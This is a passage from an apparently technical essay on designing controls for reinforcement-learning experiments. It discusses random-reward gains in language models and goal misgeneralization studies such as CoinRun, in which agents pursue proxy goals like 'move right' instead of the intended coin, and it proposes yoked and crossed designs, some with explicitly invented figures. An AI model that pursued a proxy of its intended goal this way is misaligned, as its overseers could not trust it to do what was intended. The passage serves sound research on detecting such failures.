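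Experiments on the effect of clipping have produced conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it over 650 training steps. However, two of their three methods for avoiding clipping made only one update per batch, so those models received an eighth as many updates. The third method switched clipping off, which made training erratic, but some of those runs reached high accuracy.

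Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and found almost the reverse. Accuracy often rose when they trained without clipping and could fall when they used it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping, which affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens.

That calculation compares the sizes of the two parts but not their directions. Random pushes partly cancel, while a small push that always goes the same way accumulates. If the random part were 17 times larger per response, a perfectly steady clipping effect would overtake it after about 17² = 289 independent responses. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation, but the two teams used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to its prompt.

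### Remembered answers

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that random rewards had helped Qwen to retrieve answers it had already memorised. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. On a newer benchmark, it reproduced none word for word and correctly answered 2 per cent.

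Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, but random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. However, unlike MATH-500, the new problems were long calculations whose answers often had many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Memorisation probably contributed to the MATH-500 result, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

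Shao and colleagues also tested on less contaminated data, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, which was held after the models' training data ended. Every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the 2024 edition, random rewards had raised accuracy by 10.2 points. This difference fits the memorisation account, but each edition has only 30 problems.

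*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that switch it from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could instead have got some of them right because its formatting improved or its reasoning style changed, so this selection partly assumes the explanation being tested.

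### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues suggested that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If *n* of the *G* responses in a group are correct, correct rewards give those responses a total push of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, before accounting for the group's standard deviation. Random rewards remove this push on average. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance of the loss also falls, which could explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models.

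But the expected loss equals the push that correct rewards would have provided, so the average net push is zero. The calculation helps explain why a strong model might suffer less from random rewards, but not why it would improve.

The experiments show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen-Math. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model made similar gains, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On difficult AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, but the Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

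Chen and colleagues concluded that contamination could not account for the gains. If the smaller Qwen model had also seen the test problems, its failure to improve shows that contamination is not enough to produce the gains. Contamination may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues noted signs of it in both the original Llama model and the model that taught the improved version.

### The starting model and the prompt

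Mao and colleagues found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, where memorised answers are a much less plausible explanation. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its broad pre-training and one from early in mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers. They then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards, using 16 runs per combination.

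| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

When both checkpoints learned from the mid-training answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of correct answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both. Something about the starting model affected how it responded to the same training.

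The table also shows why averages and best runs should be examined separately. The mid-training checkpoint's 80 per cent run came from the pre-training answers, but its average gain was three times larger with its own answers. The 80 per cent run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain with the pre-training answers. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. With the checkpoint's own answers, the average gain would still be about 11.7 points without the best run.

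Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23 per cent at any measurement. The instruction clearly made large gains possible, but we can't tell from the best run how common they were.

Random reward can improve one checkpoint of a model and harm a nearby one. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random reward ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Experimenters therefore can't assume that the effect of uninformative reward at one checkpoint applies to the next.

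### Gains from a low starting score

Some of the apparent improvement may come from testing the original models badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported starting scores were well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model scores when the original is tested properly. Better prompts, a more suitable sampling temperature, longer output limits and more reliable answer extraction could raise scores without training.

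Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat format substantially lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training. Training then raised its accuracy to roughly what it could already achieve without the format, so they concluded that the model had largely learned to cope with the format.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that adding a prompt unrelated to the task raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, with no training. This is close to the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, although the two gains need not have the same cause.

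A low starting score exaggerates how much each agent has learned, but it doesn't by itself bias the difference between contingent and yoked agents, because both take the same test. It can still make the two look more alike than they are if both quickly learn the answer format and the test leaves little room for other learning to affect the score.

### Measuring a baseline that moves

These explanations can all be partly right, and an experimenter usually doesn't need to choose between them. It is more important to find out how much uninformative reward changes the behaviour of the agent under study.

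Besides running reference agents, the experimenter should test the original checkpoint with several reasonable prompts and settings, and report its best score alongside the default one. For a language model, another useful control is to train it with a reward given only for putting its answer in the required format. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, this reward alone raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

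The test material should be new to the model. In a maths study, that means newly generated problems similar in style and difficulty to the old ones. In the grid-world with the key in the corner, it means new boards. If the yoked agent's behaviour changes only on familiar boards, training may have strengthened memorised routes.

Repeating the experiment in several model families shows whether the result depends on tendencies that one family started with. Each family needs its own reference and yoked agents, because comparing a contingent Llama agent with a yoked Qwen agent would reveal little about the effect of contingency.

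To test clipping, the experimenter should remove it from both the contingent and yoked agents. One method is to make a single update from each batch, so that every ratio stays at 1, and run enough batches to match the original number of updates. Another is to switch clipping off, which keeps the batches the same but can make training collapse. In one of Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, the distilled Llama model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply when its updates became too large.

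Experimenters also need many seeds when jumps are rare. If one run in 16 improves dramatically, an experimenter with five runs has a 72 per cent chance of seeing no jump, and needs 47 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Plotting every run is better than reporting only the mean, and comparisons of best runs are fair only if each condition has the same number of runs.

### When both agents change

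Because uninformative reward can change the yoked agent's behaviour, the experimenter has to compare that agent with the reference agent as well as with the contingent one. The table gives invented results for how often each agent visits the empty corner in probe episodes.

| Reference | Yoked | Contingent | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 90% | Uninformative reward increased the habit, and contingency increased it further |
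| 20% | 90% | 90% | The habit could develop without contingency |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | Contingency preserved a habit that otherwise weakened |
| 50% | Half the copies 0%, half 100% | 90% | Yoked copies probably developed habits by accident, which their average of 50% hides |

The case in the third row would be easy to miss without a yoked agent, because the contingent agent behaves just like the reference agent. Something similar happened in Schulz's first experiment, where the contingent copies kept an existing habit and the yoked copies mostly lost it.

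Subtracting the yoked agent's change from the contingent agent's can understate the effect of contingency. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. Contingency may have been responsible for more than those 7.7 points, because both kinds of training may draw out the same existing ability. Correct rewards might have produced the full gain even in a model that random rewards couldn't improve. The two models also did not receive matched reward streams, because the random rewards were assigned with a fixed probability.

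An experimenter can investigate this overlap by removing a suspected cause, such as clipping, from both agents' training. Suppose both agents visit the corner more often after ordinary training, but only the contingent agent does so when trained without clipping. Contingency would then be enough to produce the habit without clipping, while the yoked agent's habit would depend on clipping. If neither agent visits the corner more often without clipping, the habit may need clipping in both cases, but the experimenter should first check that the contingent agent can still learn to reach the key.

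## Why matched reward alone does not identify the goal

Even a yoked comparison free of all these errors would not reveal which goal the agent learned. In the grid-world with the key in the corner, every training episode that ends at the key also ends at the corner. If K stands for reaching the key and C for reaching the corner, then during training:

P(reward | K) − P(reward | not K) = P(reward | C) − P(reward | not C)

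For the contingent agent, reward has a contingency of 1 on reaching the key and on reaching the corner, because the agent is rewarded whenever it reaches them and never otherwise. Both contingencies are 0 for the yoked agent, whose rewards don't depend on where it goes. No control trained on these boards could remove one contingency and keep the other. Rewarding the corner instead of the key wouldn't help either, because the two rules give rewards in the same episodes.

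The table gives invented figures for how often each agent would finish in the top-right corner of the training boards under three explanations.

| Why the contingent agent goes to the top right | Contingent | Yoked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to seek the key | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| It learned to seek the corner | 95% | 20% | 75 points |
| It has a habit that needs no contingency | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

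A difference of 75 points is strong evidence against the third explanation. The experimenter can conclude that the walk to the top right developed because reward depended on what the agent did. But the result is equally likely under the first two explanations. If D is the observed difference, Bayes' rule gives:

P(key | D) / P(corner | D) = [P(D | key) / P(D | corner)] × [P(key) / P(corner)]

The ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1, so the experiment does not change the odds, however many pairs of agents are run. If corners are easier to learn than keys, the contingent agent's learning speed might be weak evidence about its goal, but the yoked agent would add no further evidence.

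In a probe episode, the contingent agent's walk to the empty corner would be the evidence for the proxy goal. Comparing it with the yoked agent would show only whether reward had to depend on the agent's actions for the habit to develop.

### CoinRun

The standard example of such a failure is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels of the game. The agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

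The test levels had the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A yoked agent would probably have learned little about crossing a level, so the two agents would have behaved very differently even if the contingent one had learned to seek the coin.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and varied how far the coin could move. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

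The two teams' results differ on whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. Both teams worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Shah and colleagues found that the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

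Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent separately. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level.

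To test whether the actor also sought the wall, the team let the agent pass through it. An actor seeking the end wall should have stopped there, where the critic's estimates were highest. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The same rewards, under the same contingency, had therefore led the actor to move right and the critic to value the wall, but had led neither to seek the coin.

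"Move right" and "go to the wall" explained the actor's behaviour equally well until the team changed the wall. Ruling out the intended goal may therefore still leave several proxy goals that could explain the behaviour.

The alternatives can also involve an object's colour or shape. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so reward depended equally on colour and shape. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials.

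### Following a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues describe a failure that no one deliberately produced. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe these rewards. In some training episodes, a second player visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this player and to remember the order after the player disappeared.

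At test time, the researchers replaced the guide with one that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed it and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. It could still find its way around the obstacles, so it had not lost its skills. Its skills did fail when the researchers turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

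In training, the agent was never rewarded just for following a guide, but whenever a guide was present, following it led to the right spheres. Episodes without a guide did not discourage the habit, because there was nobody to follow. Two goals can therefore remain indistinguishable even if one applies in only some training episodes.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the training data did contain information that distinguished the goals. An agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which gave protection but no reward. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though only apples had earned it reward.

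The agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes, but it did not always put shields first. An experimenter testing whether an agent seeks the key or the corner may likewise find that it does some of both.

### When the goals rarely diverge

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how a proxy can survive training that sometimes penalises it. They call a training level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy but do poorly on the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

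Training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can produce the agent that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability, which depends on what the network and the algorithm learn most easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the share of distinguishing levels in three grid-world games. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. We therefore can't use the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun to predict the share needed in other games.

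If the key is rarely away from the corner, a yoked agent would not help show which of the two an agent has learned to seek. Suppose they are apart in 1 per cent of episodes. An agent that always walks to the corner can still earn a reward in the other 99 per cent, so reward depends only slightly more on reaching the key than on reaching the corner. Yoking removes both dependences, because a yoked agent's reward does not depend on where it goes. The experimenter would learn more by checking the training log for where the original agent went in the 1 per cent of episodes when the key was away from the corner.

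### Many reward functions behind one policy

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a similar ambiguity when they try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to every step the agent could take, and look for one that would explain the behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data.

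Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for taking action *a* and moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Along any route, Φ for each later state is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. Every route from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best. This is true in any environment, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which of the two functions the agent has.

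The ambiguity matters more in situations that never arose in training. If the key's position is part of the state, states with the key in the bottom-left corner are unreachable on the training boards. Skalse and colleagues proved that even an endless record of behaviour would not constrain the rewards in unreachable states, even if the agent tried every action from time to time, and "seek the key" and "seek the corner" differ only in those states.

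The behavior of an agent that always takes the best action reveals even less about its goal. The agent may never visit some states it could reach, and the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they wouldn't make a different route better than its usual one.

A change in how the environment works can also expose a difference that training had hidden. For example, a button might send the agent to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either room. Another gives 2 in room 1 and nothing in room 2. The button is worth 1 on average under both, so agents with these functions would behave identically. If the button changes to always lead to room 1, it is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. Given an alternative worth 1.5, only the second agent would press it.

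Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any expected value you choose, some reward function fits the original behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result holds when rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do in this example.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by observing the agent in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separated superficial ambiguity, such as whether every reward is doubled, from ambiguity that better-chosen environments can remove. If the observer can choose any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two sufficiently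 different environments can be enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, provided the agent also values some randomness in its choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a mathematical test for whether a set of agents and environments is enough.

It is often unnecessary to identify the reward function completely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the remaining reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. In the grid-world, the experimenter only needs to eliminate enough of them to predict whether the agent will go to the key or the corner.

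These methods also need an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions, usually that it comes close to maximising them. Without such an assumption, new environments may not help identify the goal, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that function, on every possible board. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler explanation is not enough to recover what an imperfectly rational agent prefers.

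### Could the agent have habits and no goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent has a reward function and keeps the same one from one environment to the next. A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent may instead have learned a collection of responses to what is on the screen, such as running right when the way is clear and jumping when there is a crate ahead. If so, the question of which goal it learned would have no answer. The agent's run through the wall seems to support this objection, because it continued past the place where it had earned all its rewards.

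Contingency can produce habits as well as goals, so this objection would undermine the attempt to infer a goal from the agent's behaviour, but not the yoked comparison itself.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, researchers who find that a system pursues a goal have found only that a particular formal model fits the system well.

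Langosco and colleagues' test of their formal definition shows how much the result can depend on the model. The definition compares agents with devices, and they tested it on paths they generated across a 20-by-20 grid. The agent headed for a particular square, while the device followed fixed rules for what to do when it faced an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. For paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the calculated probability that an agent had produced them was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened to meet a memorised route, it was 0.07.

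The device was at a disadvantage because its rules used only the type of square in front of it. A table listing the best move from each of the 400 squares would also lead to the old location every time, but we would hardly say that a table has a goal.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a behavioural goal predicts what an agent will do in new situations. If the experimenter rearranges the walls, the old table may send the agent into a wall. An agent that seeks the top-right corner should find a new way there, even if it has to go left or down first. If the agent does this on many unfamiliar boards, seeking the corner explains its behaviour much better than a new set of habits for each board. If the agent keeps pushing up and right against a wall until the episode ends, the sceptic's explanation is better.

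*Goal Misgeneralization* defines an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there without further training. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may fit the behaviour in one setting, and that different goals may fit it in another.

This definition is enough to predict where the grid-world agent will go, but it does not specify how many new situations the prediction has to cover. It also leaves the boundary between success and failure unclear. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment but does not formally specify what counts as low. An agent that collects 60 per cent of the moved coins could therefore count as either a success or a failure.

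It can also be hard to tell whether an agent lacks a goal or lacks the skill to achieve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Most of the models it tested could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task. Most were not fully goal-directed by this measure, which suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

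Behaviour also doesn't always show whether an agent values something for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that saw only this choice wouldn't know whether to cook more vegetables or look for a healthier ice cream.

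Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a game where agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It might have come to value keys for themselves, or it might still have been collecting them to open chests, without adjusting to how many it needed.

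An agent may also behave as intended because doing so serves some other goal. More behavioural tests might not expose this, which is one reason *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* also examines the model's internal representations. For language models, there is less agreement about which goals to test for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding or fleeing, but that researchers still dispute which drives, if any, language models have.

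## Separating the intended goal from its proxy at equal reward

To find out whether the grid-world agent seeks the key or the corner, an experimenter can compare it with agents rewarded for only one of them. A crossed design produces these agents by rewarding the intended goal in one arm of the experiment and the proxy in another, on boards where the key's location is no longer tied to the corner.

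### Five arms and a probe

All five arms start from copies of one checkpoint and train for the same number of updates on boards of 8 by 8 squares:

- **Key and corner.** This is the original training. The key is always in the top-right corner, and reaching it earns a reward.
- **Key only.** The key is on a random square, and only reaching the key earns a reward.
- **Corner only.** The boards are the same as in the key-only arm, but only reaching the top-right corner earns a reward.
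- **Yoked.** The agent trains on the original boards and receives the reward stream of a key-and-corner agent.
- **Reference.** The agent acts on the original boards without reward learning.

Each arm needs fresh copies of the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to find an object of one colour and shape, then retrained copies of them to find another. After retraining, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when these were no longer part of the goal. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a lot. A corner-only agent made by retraining a key-only agent might therefore keep some preference for keys.

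After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs unrewarded probe episodes on new boards. The agent starts equally far from the key and the corner, and the episode ends when it reaches either one or runs out of time.

The intended goal and the proxy goal must also both be reachable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a maze game in which the intended goal is for a mouse to collect cheese and the proxy goal is for it to reach the top-left corner. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy does equally well on the intended goal, so walking to the corner is not a mistake.

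These invented results are averages over 20 agents per arm:

| Arm | Reached key first | Reached corner first | Reached neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and corner | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Key only | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Corner only | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Yoked | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Reference | 12% | 13% | 75% |

The key-and-corner agents behave almost exactly like the corner-only agents. On a scale where the key-only agents' rate of corner visits is 0 and the corner-only agents' rate is 1, they score (86 − 4)/(90 − 4) = 0.95. This suggests that the original training taught them to seek the corner.

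The other arms strengthen this conclusion. If the key-only agents had also gone to the corner in 60 per cent of probes, perhaps because keys were hard to see on the new boards, the figure of 86 per cent would be much weaker evidence. The yoked and reference agents rarely reach the corner, so the habit needed contingent reward.

The one remaining difference between the arms is that the key-and-corner agents never saw a key outside the corner in training, while the key-only and corner-only agents often did. Unfamiliar boards could have confused the key-and-corner agents, but those agents reached either the key or the corner in 94 per cent of probes, so they evidently retained their skills.

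### Results that fit neither goal

Suppose the key-and-corner agents had instead reached the key first in 24 per cent of probes, the corner first in 26 per cent, and neither in 50 per cent. Their results would not match those of either single-goal arm. They might have got lost on unfamiliar boards, or they might have learned to seek a key in a corner, which the probe boards never offer. The experimenter could check by putting the key back in the top-right corner among new walls. If the agents still got lost, the problem would be their navigation skill, but if they went straight to the key, the combined goal would remain possible.

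A result of 46 per cent for the key, 48 per cent for the corner and 6 per cent for neither would also need a closer look. Every agent might be choosing each target about half the time, perhaps because it learned to pursue both. Moving one target closer would show whether distance decides the choice. Or half the agents might always go to the key and the other half always to the corner. In that case the average would not describe any individual agent, and chance events in training would have determined which goal each one learned.

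### Equal frequency or equal contingency

The corner never moves, so agents will probably learn to reach it more easily than the key. Suppose key-seekers succeed in 80 per cent of training episodes and corner-seekers in 95 per cent. If every success earns a reward, corner-seekers are rewarded more often, which could affect how they behave in the probes.

The simplest remedy is to reward the corner-seekers for only some of their successes. If each success is rewarded with probability 0.80/0.95 = 0.842, they receive 0.95 × 0.842 = 0.80 rewards per episode, the same as the key-seekers. But the contingency of reward on reaching the corner then falls from 1 to 0.842, while the contingency on reaching the key stays at 1. If the corner-seekers were less consistent in the probes, we wouldn't know whether corners make weaker goals or these agents had weaker training.

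It is possible to equalise both quantities by also rewarding some of the key-seekers' failures. Let *s* be an arm's success rate, *b* the chance of a reward after a failure, and *d* the contingency, so that a success earns a reward with probability *b* + *d*. Then:

reward frequency = b + s × d

For both arms to have the same reward frequency and the same *d*, *b* must be 0.15 × *d* higher for the key-seekers. The largest contingency *d* that allows this is 1/1.15 = 0.870. At that value, corner-seekers would be rewarded after 87.0 per cent of successes and no failures, and key-seekers after every success and 13.0 per cent of failures. Both would be rewarded in 82.6 per cent of episodes.

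The two kinds of training still aren't equivalent, because key-seekers are sometimes rewarded for failing and corner-seekers sometimes receive nothing for succeeding. If we treat success and failure like the two buttons in the earlier example, the average push towards success is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*) × *d*. This is 0.139 for the key-seekers and 0.041 for the corner-seekers, who fail too rarely to learn much from comparing the two outcomes. Success rates also change during training, so the program has to keep recalculating the probabilities.

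The experimenter could instead make the corner harder to reach, by adding walls near it or shortening the time limit, until corner-seekers also succeed in 80 per cent of episodes. Every success can then earn a reward, which equalises both the frequency of reward and its contingency on success. However, the corner-seekers now practise on different boards. If they are better at getting around obstacles in the probes, the extra walls may be the reason. The change also hides how much easier the corner was to learn, and that difference could help explain why the original agents chose it.

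| Method | Reward frequency (key, corner) | Contingency (key, corner) | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward every success | 0.80, 0.95 | 1, 1 | Frequency |
| Reward 84.2% of corner successes | 0.80, 0.80 | 1, 0.842 | Contingency |
| Also reward 13.0% of key failures, and 87.0% of corner successes | 0.826, 0.826 | 0.870, 0.870 | Success rate, and which episodes have misleading rewards |
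| Make the corner harder to reach | 0.80, 0.80 | 1, 1 | Boards and skills practised |

A good precaution is to train two corner-only arms, one rewarded for every success and the other for 84.2 per cent of successes. If they behave alike in the probes, a mismatch in reward rate of this size probably doesn't matter. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* describes a similar check with rats. The experimenters matched the reward rates of two groups on different schedules and gave a third group a higher chance of reward. Without the third group, equal response rates in the first two might only have meant that the rats were insensitive to reward probability.

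### Colour and shape in a thousand agents

Colour and shape present the same problem as the key and the corner. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In that experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

The original set-up was flawed because the program shrank each image before the agent saw it. This erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

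Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, five squares wide with no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours. This shortened a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents, usually 100 per condition, and tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes per comparison. Agents in the same condition differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

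Agents often step on one object by accident on the way to the other. To measure this, the researchers made one object invisible and found that agents still touched it first about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore counted a choice rate of 80 per cent as a full preference. They also recorded how long each agent took, since a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent needed 96.

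The agents all received the same reward for the same object, a yellow line. After training, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this variation to how the network receives colour, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid will not detect a red line properly, and will go to the yellow gem. When the researchers replaced the textured backgrounds with black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents divided roughly evenly between them. An agent's choice between those two lines also helped predict its choice between the gem and the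 red line, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation.

This explanation is incomplete. The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent using only that grid would need another reason to prefer the line, and its shape is an obvious candidate. In another condition, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid was useful. They expected no preference for the wrong feature, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers could not explain.

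### Why an agent might prefer one feature

An agent may walk past the key because it has no preference for keys or because it didn't detect the key. The key-only arm shows that the network can learn to detect keys, but not that the key-and-corner agent did. To test this, the experimenter could briefly retrain that agent with rewards for reaching keys on random squares. If it learned much faster than a reference agent, it had probably already learned something about keys. Slow learning would be harder to interpret, because Brown and Young found that existing preferences can hinder the learning of new ones.

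An agent might also see both features and learn the easier one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the right answer from how available it is to the network. It describes earlier experiments in which image models usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to extract from the untrained network. Models sometimes relied on a simple feature even when a more complicated one predicted the answer better.

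*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) supports this. A network could classify images using either a simple pattern or a symbol, and it favoured the pattern. When researchers trained networks on each cue alone, the symbol took by far the longest to learn. The network began to use the symbol as well once some of the patterns were misleading.

Which feature is easier depends on the set-up. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), three kinds of network all relied strongly on colour when other cues were equally useful for classifying simple images. Brown and Young's maze agents generally relied more on shape. Their preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers offered 108 agents 276 pairs of objects, and one score per object for each agent predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held out from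 fitting.

In the crossed design, the experimenter can measure ease of learning by counting the updates that the key-only and corner-only agents need to reach the same success rate. If the corner takes 100 updates and the key takes 600, ease of learning is a likely reason the original agents came to seek the corner. This would explain how they acquired the goal but would not be evidence against their having it.

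### Why one seed is not enough

If half of all training runs produce agents that seek the corner and half produce agents that seek the key, an experimenter with one run will find a clear, reproducible preference in that agent but learn nothing about the other half. Testing the agent on a thousand more boards won't help, because each training run counts as one independent observation, just as each pair does in a yoked comparison.

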